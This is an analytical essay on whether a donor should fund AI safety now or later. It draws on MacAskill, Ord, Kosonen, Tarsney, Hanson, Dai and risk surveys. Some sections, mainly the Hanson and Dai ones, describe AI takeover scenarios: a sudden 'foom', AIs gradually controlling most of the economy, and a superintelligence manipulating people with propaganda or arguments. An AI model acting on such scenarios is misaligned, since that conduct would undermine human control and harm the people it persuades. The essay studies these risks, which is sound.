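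His doubts about self-improvement are less convincing now than in October 2025. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up its own development, although they don't show whether the acceleration will continue. His doubts about the size of the drop hold up better. Very capable AI could help people design both vaccines and pathogens, and there is no good evidence that defence would win by a factor of 2,000. Lasting control seems a more direct route to very low risk, but it requires a degree of permanent power that many people would consider a disaster.

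### The hinge of history

Even if the perils last only one century, the donor still has to choose when in that century to give, such as 2026 or 2035. She needs to know whether money does more good now than at any later time she could arrange for someone to spend it. Philosophers have debated a bolder version of this question since Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history".

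In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) makes the idea more precise by defining how influential a time is as the expected good someone could do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time rather than investing them. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, would not have been influential in this sense.

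MacAskill argues that if the future is vast, people alive today are very unlikely to be among the most influential ever. His prior, the probability he assigns before considering specific evidence, treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. With 100 trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the person were in that group as if they weren't. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about three. The arguments for an imminent turning point were informal, and MacAskill didn't think they could provide evidence nearly as strong as required.

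He thinks a mistake in the reasoning is a more likely explanation. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, we naturally conclude that nobody shuffled it. People have also felt before that their own time was exceptional. In ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill also argues from history that a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the long-run future would have done better to pass money on to people today. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, and had no idea of most existential risks. If knowledge continues to improve, future people should be better placed to help than people today.

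Ord challenged the prior in the comments on an earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). If extinction or a permanent lock-in of values happens early, it can't happen later, so earlier centuries should get a larger share of the probability. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that hasn't happened in n periods has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of happening in the next one, if nothing else is known about how likely it is.

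Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a one in 2,002 chance of a pivotal event in this one. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance about 5%. A variant of this calculation that Ord likes better gives 2.5%.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 5%, evidence as weak as that single randomised trial raises the probability to 14%, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 raises it to 84%. With the prior of one in 100,000 used in MacAskill's post, a Bayes factor of 100 raises the probability to only about one in 1,000.

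MacAskill replied that Ord's method gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under it, the first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person who would ever live, even knowing that billions more would probably follow. The result also depends on whether the count starts with the first mammals or with the industrial revolution. Ord answered that he would use the method only where the future population is radically unknown, or where an early event prevents later ones, as extinction does. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century.

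MacAskill's reasoning is compatible with a high risk of extinction now if the future is likely to be short, but it nearly rules out the time of perils, in which a high risk now is followed by a vast future. That seems too strong a conclusion to reach before looking at the evidence. Someone unsure which prior to use should also end up much closer to Ord, since giving Ord's 5% only a tenth of the weight produces a combined prior of at least 0.5%, 500 times MacAskill's one in 100,000. MacAskill's own estimate in 2019, after considering the arguments, was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called it very unstable.

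Much of this dispute is irrelevant to the donor, who can't realistically send money a million years ahead. MacAskill accepts this and also considers the narrower claim that people today are among the most influential of the next thousand years. He thinks the best evidence that the present is special is its rapid growth, which cannot last. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth also means that people reach dangerous technologies sooner. But the argument applies about equally well to any time in the next few centuries, so it only weakly supports acting in 2026. Fast change can also make longtermists less influential by disrupting their long-term plans.

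### How far MacAskill has moved

In a 2025 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. Since 2017 he had been informally comparing two ways of making predictions. One extends broad historical trends and assumes that the present isn't special, as his hinge argument did. The other looks at the mechanisms behind a particular change. He judged that the second had done better on COVID, solar power and AI. The evidence about AI had also improved, with systems doing well on tests of machine learning research.

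He argued that the coming years would be unusual because fast-growing investment would take AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He expected far more progress towards AGI in the next five to ten years than in any other decade. This is a better argument for acting soon than the one from economic growth, because it applies to a particular decade.

In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade or less. MacAskill illustrated this in the interview by imagining that the century after 1925 had passed ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would have started about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day, but people would not have made decisions any faster.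 MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave all the resulting problems to future AI systems, and that some preparation has to start now.

He has continued in this direction in 2026. In January, Forethought, where he is now a researcher, published his work on an international project to develop AGI and on a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. But he and Mia Taylor also published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that month, so he hasn't concluded that preparing for AGI to arrive soon does the most good.

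MacAskill's change of mind is only modest evidence. He admits that his comparison of forecasting methods was informal, and that superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) don't share many of his current views. His change of mind also rests mostly on AI forecasts, which the donor has already counted in q, her estimate of the chance that the critical period comes before 2035. Raising q again because he now finds those forecasts convincing would count them twice. But she also shouldn't reject a high q merely because it would make her decade one of the most important in history.

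## Does the argument rest on probabilities too small to act on?

Estimating q is worthwhile only if a gift that arrives in time does some good, which depends on c, the amount by which the donor's money would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe. A small c gives her no reason to wait, but it affects her choice between AI safety and bednets, and many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value.

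### Pascal's mugging

Kosonen (2022) retells Bostrom's standard example in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. Suppose a stranger stops the donor in the street, asks for a little money, and promises to use magic to give her a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. He is almost certainly lying. But if she thinks he has even a minute chance of delivering whatever he promises, he can raise his offer until paying him has a higher expected value than walking away. If she maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, she hands over the money. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good.

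*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor choosing between two uses of $2,000. The donor can prevent one death from malaria for certain, or pay for research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. The research therefore has the higher expected value, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. This should worry longtermists who defend AI safety by its expected value alone, because the same reasoning would favor funding the positronium research over AI safety.

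Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is outweighed by some tiny chance of a large enough good. In Wilkinson's exact definition, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that

V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept this, since V only has to exceed v ÷ ε.

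### The argument from small trades

Fanaticism is hard to reject, even though it sounds absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of success by only 0.1%, so refusing any single swap seems far too cautious. After 693 swaps, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

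If every swap is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. That is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The main way to avoid it is to be what they call timid, which means holding that at some point in the chain, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. The only other way is to deny transitivity.

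Wilkinson builds the same chain with strangers' lives. The first option saves one person for certain, and the next saves ten billion people with a probability of 0.999999. Anyone who stops at some point along the chain must reject a slightly higher chance of failure, however many more lives the next option could save.

Timidity also has odd consequences for ordinary choices. The simplest timid view limits how valuable the world can be, so extra lives count for less as the total approaches the limit. The value of saving a life may then depend on how many happy lives there have been elsewhere, and a donor might need to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

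Fanaticism also has a serious drawback. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good that is certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, adds a problem with one of the main principles used to support fanaticism, that events in distant galaxies shouldn't affect which of two options here is better. If the principle applies without restriction, including to lotteries with infinitely many possible results, it is inconsistent with fanaticism, although a restricted version still supports it. Russell concludes that every consistent view is very strange. The donor would therefore do well to find a case for AI safety that doesn't require her to decide whether to accept fanaticism.

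### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, which would mean walking away from the mugger. Wilkinson reports that one of Monton's reasons is that people only live once. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it pays off on average over many choices, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win from gambles as unlikely to pay off as the devil's last ticket.

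Wilkinson replies that this works better for choices about a person's own life than for moral choices, because many people make moral choices and their gains and losses can average out. This is fair for moderately small probabilities. But if ten billion people each took a thousand gambles with a one in 10²¹ chance of success, the chance of even one win would be about one in 100 million.

Rounding small probabilities down to zero requires a threshold, and Kosonen's working paper for the Global Priorities Institute discusses several. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, which most people that age ignore. The mathematician Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. Monton leaves the choice to each person, within reason.

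The main problem with any threshold is that it makes the right decision depend on how someone describes the risk. The researcher Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, estimates very roughly that crossing a British road without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of injury. Under Buffon's threshold, nobody would need to look before any particular crossing. But a person who crossed one road a day for 70 years without looking would have nearly a one in five chance of injury. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore every risk below a threshold also have no reason to prefer a much smaller risk to a larger one if both fall below it.

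Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities, which is that the evidence is usually too coarse to support them. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one in 10²⁰ chance that the mugger is honest from a one in 10³⁰ chance. This claim is more modest than Monton's because it applies only to probabilities the evidence can't support, not all small ones.

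### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are far higher than the probability that the mugger has magic powers, though people often treat the two as similar. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the spread of answers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers, one of the largest conducted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent figures from a panel of AI experts. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* (November 2026). For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger.

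| Who answered | When | What AI would cause | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Expert panel, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | May–June 2026 | Deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | May–June 2026 | The same | Median 10% |
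| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | 2026 | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |
| 22 forecasters and experts | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |

These estimates are of different events. Humanity could recover even from a disaster that killed a tenth of its people, but it could permanently lose control of the future without anyone dying. The expert panel's answers also depend heavily on how fast AI advances. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Rapid progress here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In that case, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale this century to AI.

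Some prominent researchers have given high figures for the next ten years. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) quotes the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and criticises it for having no data behind it. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. That adds little, because the models have probably learned from what people have written, including the surveys.

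The sceptics' best objection is that these numbers are guesses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, compares them to a forecast that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. Nobody would accept that figure without asking for evidence, and nobody has a tested model of human extinction by AI. Forecasters' records on easier questions don't make up for the lack of one. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risk, it found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. This is some reason to distrust forecasts of low risk that assumed slow progress, but it doesn't show that the higher forecasts are right.

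The objection is a strong argument against a government imposing costly restrictions because the risk is "10%", but a much weaker reason to ignore the risk. Rounding it down to zero under Buffon's threshold requires confidence that it is below one in 10,000, and justifying that confidence would take the same evidence that is missing. Even the sceptics in the 2023 exercise put the risk at 0.12%, twelve times the threshold.

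### The difference one gift makes

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't answer the worry about Pascal's mugging. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic for $100. The offer is still a mugging, because paying would almost certainly change nothing. The worry is about how much a given act or budget changes the probability of catastrophe. To defend her gift, a donor has to show that this change is large enough to take seriously.

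The donor can estimate her share of the risk reduction by dividing up the whole field's effect. Suppose, for illustration, that over ten years everyone working on AI safety together cuts the probability of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and that this takes 5,000 people at $200,000 each per year, or $10 billion in total. One person's equal share of the reduction is 0.01 ÷ 5,000, or one in 500,000. The donor's $100,000 pays for half a year of one person's work, a twentieth of the ten years, so its share is one in 10 million.

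An extra person or dollar probably achieves less than the average, since people tend to take the best opportunities first. The table therefore includes one case in which they achieve a tenth of the average, and another that uses Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000.

| Assumption | Ten years of one person's work | The donor's $100,000 |
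|---|---|---|
| Equal share of a one-point reduction | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| A tenth of an equal share | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill's assumption | 1 in 50 million | 1 in a billion |

People often act on probabilities this small. Lewis considers the chance that one vote decides an election. A simple estimate is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. With ten million voters, that is between one in 10 million and one in a million. Someone who votes for the sake of the whole country accepts odds much like the donor's because the result affects so many people.

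Airline pilots also act on small probabilities, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A pilot who skips the briefing on what to do if an engine fails during take-off will almost certainly land safely anyway, so each briefing lowers the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million.

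Lewis proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging, and considers one in ten billion small enough to raise the worry. Ten years of the student's work would exceed that threshold on the most favourable assumption. The donor's gift alone would not exceed it on any of the assumptions, but Lewis adds that a risk should count if it does so on at least one reasonable way of grouping actions together. A thousand gifts like hers would exceed it, cutting the risk by one in 10,000, if each achieved an equal share.

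The mugger's offer has a tiny chance of working because his story is almost unbelievable, while the donor's gift has a tiny chance of being decisive mainly because thousands of people share the work. If she doubled the number of donors in her calculation and changed nothing else, the total effect would double, but a thousand payments to the mugger would be hardly more likely to work than one.

The donor's case is weaker than the pilot's or the voter's in one respect. Airlines have learned from past accidents which precautions work, and voters know that officials will count their votes. The donor has no comparable record to rely on, and her money could also do harm, for example by helping a company release dangerous models sooner. If a gift has a three in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a two in 10 million chance of causing one, c is the difference, one in 10 million. If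 those chances are reversed, she should keep her money. Whether safety work reduces risk in practice therefore matters more to her than how small c is.

### Can longtermists ignore small probabilities?

Some critics reject longtermism because they think it depends on tiny probabilities that sensible people ignore. Kosonen replies that the case for longtermism holds even if we ignore them. She considers three arguments against longtermism.

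According to the Low Risks Argument, existential risks can be ignored because each is too improbable. Kosonen answers that most published estimates of these risks for this century are above any reasonable threshold. The risks fall below it only if they are divided finely enough, just as the danger of crossing roads seems negligible if each crossing is counted separately. An asteroid destroying humanity on 4 January 2055 is improbable enough to ignore, but extinction from a pandemic at some time this century isn't, and a simple threshold provides no way to decide how specifically to describe a risk.

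She also considers a more careful rule called tail discounting, under which we rank all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extreme ends of the range. Extinction would still count because it is nowhere near either end. There is a real chance of a worse outcome, such as a world dominated by suffering, and a real chance of a better one.

According to the Small Future Argument, extinction is likely enough to matter, but space settlement and digital minds are too improbable to count, so the future might hold too few people for longtermism to be right. Kosonen compares AI safety with bednets, which save 2.5 lives for $10,000. Like Greaves and MacAskill, she cautiously assumes that $10,000 of AI safety work cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. If the population settles at 11 billion and people live for 80 years, AI safety saves more lives than bednets as long as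 humanity lasts another 265 years. Thorstad's Simple Model gives humanity four centuries even at a constant risk of 20% per century. Pandemic prevention needs a longer future to save more lives than bednets, but on Kosonen's figures a million years is enough.

The No Difference Argument is the most serious one for the donor. On this argument, each person's chance of preventing extinction is too small to count, and on the figures above, c is at least a thousand times smaller than Buffon's threshold. Kosonen answers with an example about asteroid defence, given here with added numbers. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and 100,000 people can each launch a rocket that has a one in 20,000 chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 10,000, nobody launches a rocket, even though launching them all would have a more than 99% chance of success. Kosonen concludes that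 people plausibly ought to consider what they can achieve together, and that the field as a whole has a more than negligible chance of preventing extinction.

A reasonable objection is that the donor controls only her own money, so if she cares only about consequences, it isn't clear why the effect of everyone's gifts should matter to her. One possible justification Kosonen considers is that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Another is evidential decision theory, under which the donor should treat her own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Both are controversial, and a donor who accepts neither needs some other reason to consider the effect of everyone's gifts.

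*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that the probabilities in a donor's choice aren't small. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without her gift and 9.99999% with it. Both are middling probabilities, and only the difference between them is tiny. If she cares about how the world turns out and not about whether she personally changes it, she is comparing two ordinary risks. Tail discounting gives her no reason to ignore the difference, because it discounts only the ends of the range of outcomes, and the difference lies in the middle.

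A critic could extend the ban to cover small differences as well as small probabilities. But Tarsney proves that applying such a ban in full means giving up at least one of three very plausible principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that any outcome could be better or worse than it is, and a minimal version of the principle that people should prefer an option that is better however things turn out. Tarsney prefers a middle position that doesn't require everyone to be a fanatic. On this view, rationality doesn't always settle whether a tiny increase in the chance of a vast good is worth a sure sacrifice, so the donor may reasonably fund AI safety, but someone who gives to bednets instead needn't be making a mistake.

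### The case from people alive today

The donor can avoid many of these difficulties by leaving future generations out of the calculation. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argues that this is also more persuasive. If advanced AI may arrive within decades, it threatens listeners and everyone they know, so asking them to care about the year 30,000 first adds an unnecessary and controversial premise.

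Spending $100,000 on bednets saves about 25 lives. With about eight billion people alive today, cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 320 million would also save 25 lives in expectation. If a $100,000 gift to AI safety achieved an equal share of the field's one-point reduction, it would save 800 lives in expectation, and a tenth of that share would save 80. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption, the gift would save only eight, about a third as many as bednets. These estimates for AI safety assume that every existential catastrophe kills everyone. If half would instead leave people alive but powerless, the gift would save half as many lives.

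Alexander makes a similar calculation. He values a one in a million chance of preventing the end of humanity at 7,000 lives, which global health charities could save for about $30 million. He doubts that longtermists would ask for $30 million for such a small chance, and concludes that the two ways of thinking rarely disagree in practice. But they would disagree more often if Greaves and MacAskill's figures are right, because on those figures $30 million of safety work does achieve that little.

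Governments have an easier test to meet than the donor. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more public spending on preventing catastrophes. Suppose the US government values each death it prevents at $10 million, close to the figure its agencies have long used. If $1 billion of AI safety work cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, it prevents 3,400 deaths in expectation among 340 million Americans, a benefit of $34 billion without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. The programme would be worth its cost even if it cut the risk by only one in three million.

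This argument suits democratic politics. Strong longtermism could justify enormous sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters are unlikely to accept those. Cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what the benefits to citizens can justify. But a programme can be worth more than it costs without being the best use of the money. A government that pays up to $10 million to prevent a death can approve work that the donor should reject, because she can save a life for $4,000.

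In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that agreement between longtermists and people concerned only with the present could easily break down. An AI that obeyed its makers might permanently entrench bad values without killing anyone, which matters far more to someone who counts later generations. People who care only about their own generation might also decide that the benefits of advanced AI are worth a considerable risk and try to speed up its development. The delays calculated from Bostrom's 2026 model suggest that the two groups could fund the same safety research today and still disagree by decades about when to launch superintelligence.

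## Why not wait until more is known about advanced AI?

The donor's gift might lower the risk of an AI catastrophe more if she waited until researchers understood the problem better. Let g be the factor by which waiting multiplies what her money achieves. By 2035, investment growth alone makes g about 1.55. If nine years of learning also made each dollar ten times as useful, g would be about 15.5, and she should wait unless she was more than about 94% sure that the critical period would come before 2035.

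### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued at length for waiting. He accepts that advanced AI will eventually deserve a lot of attention, but doubts that people can do much useful work on controlling it before they have seen it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war, when they would have known nothing about the weapons or the states that own them. He thinks it makes sense to build up a research field only shortly before someone needs it.

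Engineers sometimes prevent failures that have never happened. Before a nuclear plant opens, they work out what would follow if each pipe burst or each strut broke, alone or in pairs, and then change the design. But they need a particular design to do this, and an abstract description of a powerful AI gives them too little to work with. Money that a donor invests today will also pay for more analysis later. In *AI risk, again*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that people who want to do something now could look for better ways to control existing organisations.

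Waiting is safe only if the early failures are small enough to learn from, and Hanson expects they will be. In an August 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, he compares AI systems with firms, cities and nations, which are more powerful than most individuals and, he says, smarter. People keep these organizations mostly under control through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving each action or understanding their motives in detail.

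Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022) argues that if an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army might do serious damage before its owners could cut off its supplies, but people already live with the risk of coups by human managers and generals. It adds that rival AIs would limit what any one AI could do, and that liability insurance could cover harm to bystanders.

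Hanson allows one main exception, which he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated as "foom". In this scenario, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI's design. The improved system helps the team find more improvements, and within hours to months it is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at improving itself. Law and competition would then come too late, so people would have to make the first design safe in advance. One small team would have to outpace everyone else combined, which is a much stronger assumption than very smart machines arriving soon. The only other good reason Hanson saw in 2017 for society to worry so early was a wish for the present generation to control all future ones, which he considered very hard and perhaps not worth doing.

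Hanson thinks foom is unlikely because innovation is rarely "lumpy", with a few big breakthroughs accounting for most of the progress. The performance of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Lumpiness also affects how soon human-level AI could arrive. Suppose it is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could happen in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which Hanson agrees would be a reason to prepare now. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it will take roughly two centuries and people will see it coming.

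Hanson told AI Impacts that some people should always be asking whether it is time to start, that 10 to 100 would probably be enough, and that it might be worth setting up a tracking system to tell everyone else when to start. He also feared that too many early warnings would make the public ignore a correct one, just as few people still listen to the enthusiasts who have said for 50 years that now is the time to colonise space.

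Bergal (2019), one of Hanson's interviewers, thought long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI. Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he later gave a median of about 2150 and was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't arrive within thirty years. On those dates, q for 2035 is close to zero and the donor should wait. But Hanson also told AI Impacts that if human-level AI was likely within 20 years using something like existing techniques, he would have no objection to safety research based on that assumption.

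### Losing control gradually

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, drafted *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* in August 2017 as a reply to Hanson. Dai gives four reasons to work on alignment urgently even if no single AI takes over the world.

Property rights may not survive once AIs are far more capable than people. Law restrains firms partly because the people who run them are not much cleverer than the people who enforce it, and that would no longer be true.

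Alignment may also make AI more expensive. Dai expects an aligned AI to cost more to design and run because it has to meet a condition that its rivals don't. If companies deploy human-level unaligned AI first, aligned systems may never catch up, and the competition that Hanson relies on for safety would work against it. A commenter replied that companies will build in control anyway, since an uncontrollable AI would be useless. That is probably right for failures that customers would notice, such as the missing taxis, but companies have much less reason to prevent harms that appear years later or fall on other people.

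Even if property rights hold, AIs might control most of the economy before anyone has solved alignment. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 passage in which Hanson expects a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months. Suppose AIs control 1% of the economy and their part doubles every three months, while the rest doubles every 15 years, as the whole economy does now. After two years, the AIs would control about 70%. Hanson expects people who invest in AI to share in the gains, but that depends on the AIs continuing to work for their owners.

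Dai's last reason is that a superintelligent AI could probably invent propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments that change people's beliefs to its benefit. Secure property rights would be little help to someone whom an AI had persuaded to give everything away. Dai sees no way for people to protect their minds from such persuasion without an equally capable AI on their side.

In 2022 Hanson was still puzzled that so many experts rejected foom but considered AI risk urgent. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* complained that he hadn't engaged with these experts' arguments, saying that people such as Christiano fear AI coups even though they don't expect progress to come in large jumps. Dai's reasons help explain how someone can hold both views. But they don't fully answer Hanson's question, because a gradual loss of control also gives people time to notice and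 respond. To answer it, Dai has to show that responding that late would fail.

### Can more money make up for a late start?

Hanson argued in the comments on Dai's post that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and much less on how long they take. If so, a donor can save now and spend heavily once the danger is visible.

One commenter compared alignment research with software development, and guessed that software output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers, because people can divide a project into only so many independent parts. Suppose 100 researchers would solve a problem in 20 years, but they have only five. On Hanson's view, 400 researchers could solve it in time. On the commenter's formula, the logarithm must be four times as large, which requires 100⁴ researchers, or 100 million. Hanson's view fits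 better if the solution is a single breakthrough that any small team could make, as with public key encryption, because twice as many teams have roughly twice the chance of making it. Another commenter thought alignment was more like discovering general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and fifty Einsteins wouldn't have been fifty times as fast.

These are guesses, and alignment is more than one problem. Many people can share the work of testing a model for thousands of different failures, but adding diplomats doesn't speed up a treaty much. AI may also let late starters catch up. If AI has raised the effective research labour at Anthropic about tenfold, as Cotra estimates, safety researchers could get similar help. But the same AI speeds up the development of more powerful systems, so safety researchers would have fewer years to use the extra labour.

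Dai thinks that the safest approaches to alignment may depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, and that starting after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would be much use and expected people to make better progress once they could see the actual systems. Dai's argument is strongest if AGI is about a century away, as Hanson believed. If AGI arrives in 2038, a century of philosophy won't be finished in time whether it starts in 2026 or 2035. That would be more reason to look for approaches that don't need the philosophy, which Dai also recommends, or to slow AI development.

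Dai also argued, more importantly for the donor, that clear warning signs will attract plenty of other funding. Her savings would then be a small addition to a large pool, at a time when the field is short of qualified researchers. Her $155,000 in 2035 might achieve less than $100,000 would in 2026, even if everyone knows much more about what to fund. The student can't save his labour in the same way, because a year spent idle doesn't give him an extra year of work later.

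### Which work to do first

Some kinds of work lose far more value than others when done early. In 2014, Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, on how timing affects the value of work on existential risk.

The main reason to delay is nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant threats poorly. Someone who spends ten years on making AI safe may then learn that another risk was greater, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway.

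Ord gives four reasons to do some things early:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction. An early correction improves all the work that follows.
- **Self-improvement** includes education, better management and political influence, which are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- **Growth** increases the resources available later. Invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.
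- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to follow one another, as when builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure about this one, since his examples from business required starting only a couple of years early.

He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks to the decades after. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the field or keep a movement going.

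Those figures depended on when he expected AI to arrive. He used a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents in the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, long enough that predictions about what the systems would look like could easily be wrong.

Ord's median estimate is now 2038, and according to Wiblin's account of an interview with him, he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The expected date has hardly changed since 2014, but it is now only 12 years away, and the decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024. His estimate of a tenth shouldn't be applied to research in 2026, especially if AGI develops from models that researchers can already test.

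Some specific research from the intervening years also turned out to be useful. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems by showing people pairs of short clips of the systems' behaviour and asking which was better. The systems only played simple video games and controlled simulated robots, but companies later used versions of the method to train chatbots. This supports Hanson's view that safety research needs concrete systems, but the researchers didn't have to wait for the systems they would eventually want to control.

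The student's doctorate counts as self-improvement. If it takes five years, he will have seven years to use it if the critical period ends in 2038, but none if it ends in 2031. The argument for learning first also weakens as the deadline approaches.

### When nobody can undo the choice

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked when a society should develop a natural area that it can't restore afterwards, if it expects to learn more about the area's value.

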